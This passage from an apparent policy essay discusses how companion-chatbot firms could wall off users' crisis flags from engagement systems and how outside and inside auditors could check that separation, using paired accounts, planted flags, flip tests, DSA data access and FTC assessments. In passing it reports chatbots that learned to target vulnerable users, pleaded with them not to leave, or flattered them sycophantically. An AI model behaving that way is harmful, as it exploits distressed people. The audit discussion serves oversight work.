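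A firewall also takes a lot of engineering. Meta says integrating its tools across its major systems took years, and one complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists label creep, the spread of labels to data that doesn't need them, among the challenges. For example, a table that uses the flag database only to filter out test accounts would inherit the database's label. Staff who keep running into pointless blocks will press for exceptions, and some of those will be mistakes.

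The maker of a small companion app can't build all this, but it probably doesn't have to. Meta considers access lists and physically separate data viable at a small scale, and a company with twenty engineers has far fewer places where a distress flag can go.

### A harm test that can block a launch but not tune it

A one-way arrangement would let a company find out whether a change harms distressed users without giving the product team data to optimize. It has four steps:

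1. The product team finishes a new version and tests it on randomly chosen users.
2. It tells the safety team which users got which version.
3. The safety team compares flagged users in the two groups, using measures of harm that it chose beforehand, such as repeat crises. Retention isn't one of them.
4. The safety team answers "pass" or "block".

The product team never learns how flagged users' engagement changed, so it can't pick the version those users find hardest to leave. The answer is derived from the flags, so the owner has to approve its release. Meta calls this kind of exception reclassification and may allow it after expert review, or when the output has gone through a privacy technique such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide any individual's data.

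A team could still use the answers to tune its product by submitting one variant after another. If a harmful version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a team that submits ten similar versions to independent tests has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The team would also learn roughly where the limit is and could push engagement up to it.

The company can reduce this risk by limiting submissions and using different users for each test. Meta does something similar with the classifiers that label its data. It judges them against human-reviewed examples, which it keeps separate from the process that improves the classifiers. In one case, a classifier seemed to improve when Meta scored it against the same model's earlier labels, but the human-reviewed examples showed that it had drifted from the policy.

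Small samples are a harder problem. At the flag rate in the earlier example, a test group of 100,000 users would include about 1,130 flagged users. If 10% of them would normally have a repeat crisis, the test could reliably detect a rise to about 14%, but not a smaller one. But only about 12% of flagged users are actually at risk. If the rate among those people rose by 10 percentage points, the average for all flagged users would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 900,000 total users in each group.

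Few companion apps have that many users to spare, so they would need other evidence, such as tests with simulated distressed users or clinicians' reviews of conversations. They would also have to decide whether to release a change when the evidence is unclear. A small company that releases every such change will release many harmful ones, but one that blocks them all will release almost nothing. It seems reasonable to demand clear evidence of safety only for changes especially likely to affect distressed users, such as those to farewells, memory, emotional tone and late-night messages.

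The measures of harm can also be misleading. If a new version makes people less willing to confide in the chatbot, the classifier will find fewer crises and the version will look safer. Voluntary user surveys could help detect this.

A product team that hears only "block" won't know what to fix. The safety team could explain the likely cause without giving figures, for example by saying that a new goodbye message keeps people up late. This reveals a little about how distressed users behave, but a team that never learns why its work failed will probably look for ways around the test.

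The arrangement also fails if the head of product can overrule a block, much as OpenAI set aside some testers' doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A company that wants a binding harm test must give the flag's owner the authority to stop a launch, and must require any executive who overrules the owner to put the reasons in writing.

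## Auditing the separation

Most of what outsiders know about how companies handle distress signals comes from the companies themselves. An auditor can check some of this with only ordinary user accounts, but other checks require access to the company's databases or training pipeline. The auditor first has to determine whether the company is claiming flag, lineage or outcome separation.

### Paired accounts

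An auditor without inside access can create pairs of accounts that differ only in that one expresses distress, and compare how the product treats them. Suppose two simulated users tell a companion app on Monday that they have moved to a new city. One adds that she is busy, and the other that she feels hopeless. From Tuesday they send the same messages at the same times, and for two weeks the auditor records every notification, discount offer and ad, as well as how the app replies when each user says goodbye.

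The auditor has to write both users' messages in advance, because the app's replies will differ and could make the conversations diverge. If the hopeless user mentions insomnia, the busy one should mention it too, perhaps blaming noisy neighbours. Otherwise an ad for a sleep remedy might reflect the topic rather than the distress. The auditor should also check that the distressed accounts got a helpline banner. If they didn't, the app may not have detected the distress, and equal treatment afterwards would be only weak evidence of separation.

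Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used this approach on Google's ads with their tool AdFisher. In one experiment they ran 1,000 fresh browsers in blocks of ten. A random half of each block visited the top 100 websites about substance abuse while the other half waited, then all of them collected ads from the Times of India's website. The browsers that had visited the substance abuse sites received ads for a rehab centre called Watershed 3,309 times (16% of their ads), while the others received none. Google's Ad Settings page, which shows users what Google has inferred about them, listed no interests for either group.

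To check whether a difference could be due to chance, AdFisher uses a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Suppose a block contains five distressed accounts and five others, and only the distressed ones get a discount offer. There are 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten, so chance alone would produce this split about 0.4% of the time. The test doesn't assume that accounts are independent, which is useful because they compete for ads from the same advertisers' budgets.

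The researcher also doesn't have to predict what will differ. AdFisher trains a classifier on the ads shown to most of the browsers, then tests whether it can identify which group each remaining browser belonged to. In the substance-abuse experiment, the classifier was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Watershed's own website was among the 100 sites visited, so the rehab centre may have paid to show ads to people who had been to its site. This weakens the rehab result as evidence that Google had inferred an addiction. Datta and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google or the advertiser was responsible. Their test with websites about mental disorders was inconclusive, so it doesn't show that Google ignored those visits.

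Results can also go out of date quickly. In another AdFisher experiment, simulated men saw ads for highly paid jobs far more often than simulated women. These ads appeared 2,170 times in May 2014 but only 48 times when the researchers repeated the experiment in July. An audit of ChatGPT's ads could become outdated just as quickly, because OpenAI has revised its ad policies so often.

### How many accounts it takes

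Suppose 20% of ordinary accounts get a discount offer within two weeks, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 25% among distressed ones. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of accounts in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75\big]}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}100.$$

The audit therefore needs about 2,200 accounts in total. Detecting a rise half as large, to 22.5%, would require about 4,200 accounts per group. An auditor who tests notifications, offers, ads and farewells separately has up to a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Correcting for this raises the number needed to detect the larger rise to about 1,550 accounts per group.

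If the auditor finds that exactly 20% of each group of 1,100 got the offer, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.3 to +3.3 percentage points. A pass therefore rules out a large effect for these simulated users, in this version of the app, over these two weeks, but the test could miss a small effect or one that appears only after months of use. The company might also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently.

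Farewell messages are easier to test than notifications and offers because an auditor can say goodbye many times in fresh chats. Notifications and offers depend on the account, so ten notifications to one account don't count as ten independent results.

### What recent audits have tried

An audit with thousands of accounts would be much larger than some recent ones. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), which audited how TikTok profiles minors for advertising, covered four topics in one location over ten days. Even at that scale, the researchers had to keep TikTok from banning their accounts, pay for machines that could analyse videos in real time, and monitor the simulated users continuously. They also warned that new accounts may not reveal how a platform treats long-standing users. This is a serious limitation for companion apps, whose most vulnerable users may have been talking to the same character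 for a year.

Two other audits show how to measure randomness. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) collected 24,255 ads on TikTok, using two identical accounts for every condition to measure how much results varied when nothing had changed. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studied ads in the online tools that AI agents use. When the researchers repeated a query exactly, the two sets of ads had an average similarity of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the topic reduced the similarity by 0.42, far more than the ordinary variation. Auditors of chatbots need a similar baseline, since a model can answer one question in many ways. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) deals with this problem for health questions.

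*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) comes closer to testing distress. Its simulated users had different vulnerabilities and goals, and each held conversations of up to ten turns with nine AI models. The researchers connected to the models through a developer interface, so they could compare replies but not notifications, ads or offers, which are part of the consumer app. An auditor of engagement systems has to use the app itself to examine those features.

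*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) describes a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. An auditor should compare the replies as well as the ads. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Auditors could check OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers by comparing paired conversations with and without an ad.

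An auditor can also watch what data an app sends from the user's device, for example to an advertising company. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) offers a framework for auditing tracking and profiling by AI browser assistants. But this kind of check would miss data that a company sends from its own servers, such as the client lists BetterHelp uploaded to Facebook.

### Judging the direction of a difference

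Distressed accounts may get different treatment because the company is protecting them, so an auditor who treated every difference as a failure would penalise the companies that protect people best. For example, ChatGPT's ad placement rules should result in fewer ads for users who talk about grief, so equal numbers of ads would suggest that the rules aren't working.

Before collecting any data, the auditor should therefore decide which differences count as harmful. More helpline links and shorter sessions would normally be protective, while late-night discounts and more pleading replies to a goodbye would be harmful. A message the next morning could be either, so the auditor would have to check whether it points to help outside the app and whether it leads to a paid plan.

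A companion app that begs every user to stay would pass a paired test. The auditor therefore also needs to measure how often the app does this, as De Freitas and colleagues did for apps' responses to users' goodbyes.

### What the Digital Services Act lets researchers see

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted outside researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, or to judge whether a company's measures against those risks are adequate. The detailed rules came into force on 29 October 2025, according to CRC's *Technical conditions and procedures*. Researchers apply through a national regulator, which for ChatGPT would presumably be Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, since OpenAI's European company is Irish. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* specifies that the data must be limited in scope,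 and necessary and proportionate to the research.

From January 2027, when ChatGPT's new duties begin, a researcher could ask OpenAI how many notifications it sent to users with and without a crisis flag. Distressed users may use the product differently anyway, so a difference between the two groups wouldn't prove that the flag mattered. But if OpenAI also supplied classifier scores, the researcher could compare users just above the threshold for a flag with users just below it. These groups should be about equally distressed, so a jump in notifications at the threshold would suggest that the flag, or the helpline banner it triggered, caused the difference.

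Article 40 lets researchers study the data a company hands over, but it doesn't entitle them to run experiments inside the company's systems. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who took part in policy discussions about the access rules, reports that significant barriers remain in practice. The rules may not cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and they exclude smaller companion apps.

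Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that Article 40(12) gives unvetted researchers a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. That won't help much here, because chats and notifications are private. But researchers have started using vetted access to investigate AI products. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using it to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

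### Tests inside the company

A regulator, or an auditor the company has hired, can examine the systems directly. Five methods are available, and none is sufficient alone:

| Method | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing data lineage | No recorded path leads from the flags to an engagement system | Unrecorded copies; proxies |
| Planting dummy flags | None of the planted flags turned up where the auditor looked | Models already trained on flags; proxies |
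| Flipping a flag | Changing the flag didn't change the model's output in the cases tested | Other copies of the flag; proxies |
| Retraining without suspect data | That data made no measurable difference to the model's behaviour | Harm that both versions cause |
| Reading experiment records and staff targets | Nobody wrote down a harmful use | Unwritten practices; what a model learned by itself |

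An auditor can trace data lineage in both directions. Following the flags forward reveals their known copies. Tracing each of the notification model's inputs back to its source may reveal a copy that has lost its label, such as an old table of helpline banners. The auditor shouldn't rely entirely on the company's own lineage map, and could pick fifty inputs at random and read the code that produces them.

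An auditor can test whether the map is complete by planting dummy flags. The company creates test accounts with ordinary, cheerful conversations, and the auditor adds crisis flags to a random half. The auditor then searches notification lists, advertising segments and exported files for the flagged accounts, and compares how the product treats the two halves. Because nothing in the conversations suggests distress, any difference beyond chance must come from the flag. This can expose a leak through a system nobody told the auditor about.

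Using more dummy accounts makes a small leak easier to detect. If a growth team has copied a random 1% of flagged accounts into a spreadsheet, the chance that at least one dummy was copied is only about 40% with 50 dummies, but 95% with 300. The dummy accounts also need to stay active, since many notification systems ignore dormant users, and as few employees as possible should know which accounts they are.

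### When a model passes the flip test

To run a flip test, the auditor feeds the same user record to a model twice, once with the crisis flag on and once with it off. If $f$ is the model's output, $s$ is the flag and $x$ is everything else, the auditor measures

$$f(x, s=1) - f(x, s=0).$$

A model that doesn't take the flag as an input will always score zero on a flip test, even if it treats at-risk users differently. Suppose an app's model sends a late-night message to 25% of users who write long messages after 2 a.m. and to 10% of other users. In the earlier example, 40% of at-risk users and 2% of everyone else wrote such messages. The model would therefore message 16% of at-risk users and 10.3% of everyone else.

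The auditor can separate the flag from its proxies by combining planted flags with paired accounts. This requires the company to let the auditor control which test accounts have a stored flag. An invented set of results for discount offers might look like this:

| | No flag stored | Flag stored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 20% got an offer | 20% got an offer |
| Distressed conversations | 27% got an offer | 27% got an offer |

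Here the flag has no effect but the conversations do, so an auditor who tested only for flag or lineage separation would miss that outcome separation had failed.

### Retraining and reading the records

To check what a model has already learned from distressed users, the auditor can have the company retrain it without the suspect data and compare how the two versions respond to simulated users in distress. Flip tests and planted flags reveal little about this. Training is partly random, so the company would have to train each version several times, and a difference between versions counts only if it exceeds the usual variation between runs. For a large chat model, the company could repeat only the last stage of training to save money.

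If the auditor removes only the crisis flags, the chatbot's behavior may not change, since some of Williams and colleagues' models learned to target vulnerable users from conversations alone. Retraining without the engagement reward would be more informative. If the chatbot then becomes less likely to discourage people from leaving, the reward was probably the cause.

Experiment records reveal decisions that tests of a model can't. An auditor would look for results broken down by crisis flag, or by a proxy such as heavy late-night users, and check whether the company released features that had harmed those users. For example, examining Facebook's ranking model wouldn't have revealed that a drop in sessions had counted against the stronger version of its 2020 "bad for the world" test.

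Staff targets matter because they influence what people look for. A notification team whose bonuses depend on daily users has a reason to find proxies for distress, even if it never intends to exploit anyone. Documents that show no problems are weak evidence of separation, since people who expect an audit may be careful about what they write down. Interviews with current and former staff would help.

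### Practical obstacles

Simulated crises can harm real people. If 1,100 test accounts talk about suicide, some of their messages may go to human reviewers, who would then have less time for users in danger. OpenAI's reviewers reportedly already struggle to keep up. An auditor could simulate milder distress, such as loneliness or grief, but this is less likely to trigger the crisis flag, and the audit is meant to test how that flag is used. Spreading the conversations over several months would reduce the burden on reviewers. Planting flags internally would avoid it, if reviewers can filter out the dummy accounts.

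Audits that click on ads can also cost advertisers money, which is partly why *Ads for Agents* didn't open any ad links. *From Scroll to Sale* had ethics board approval, although many audits with simulated accounts don't count as research on human subjects. Such approval seems wise for any audit that imitates people in crisis.

Terms of service often forbid fake or automated accounts. A company can close researchers' accounts halfway through an audit, and the researchers may worry about being sued. Laws could protect good-faith audits, but a company that wanted to show its claims were true could also give researchers permission.

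An inside auditor, by contrast, can see too much. Companies should be especially reluctant to share crisis conversations with outsiders, and an audit meant to protect users shouldn't create another copy of them. Flip tests can use invented records. For comparisons that need real users, the company can run the auditor's code and return only totals. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and even under California's Adam's Law, which requires audits, an operator may restrict note-taking.

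### The record of FTC-ordered assessments

An auditor who depends on the audited company for business has a reason not to find problems. The FTC has relied on company-paid reviews for years, and their record is poor. Its 2012 settlement with Facebook required an outside review within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. An early review found that Facebook's privacy programme met or exceeded the settlement's requirements, according to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. Facebook redacted part of that review as a trade secret. A later review also found no issues, despite the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, according to the headline of a Talking Points Memo discussion, *Facebook Audit For FTC Finds No Issues Despite Cambridge Analytica Scandal*.

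Part of the explanation is that these reviews are usually assessments, not audits. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains that an audit measures compliance against criteria fixed in advance, whereas an assessment certifies that a company meets a standard it has set for itself. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that a company can change that standard from one assessment to the next, as Facebook did. The assessor needs only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, so a written policy often counts as evidence. Gizmodo Australia reported that Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum criticized FTC staff who confused the two terms in public.

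A chatbot company under such an order could write a policy that growth teams may not read crisis flags, and the assessor could accept the policy as proof that they don't. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, criticised this reliance on companies' own assertions and recommended that the FTC specify in more detail what assessors must cover, including how consumers' data flows through the company's systems and any violations during the period under review. For distress signals, an order could go further and require planted flags and paired accounts, with pass marks that the regulator sets.

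The FTC has since tightened its data security orders. The agency can now approve or reject the assessor every two years, and senior officers must certify each year that the company is complying. This gives assessors a reason to care about the regulator's opinion as well as their client's, though the client still pays them. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, argued after the Facebook revelations that the FTC lacks the resources to administer its orders properly. More demanding tests would need staff who can check the results, and an agency without enough of these staff might do better to audit a few large companies thoroughly than to collect reports from every company.
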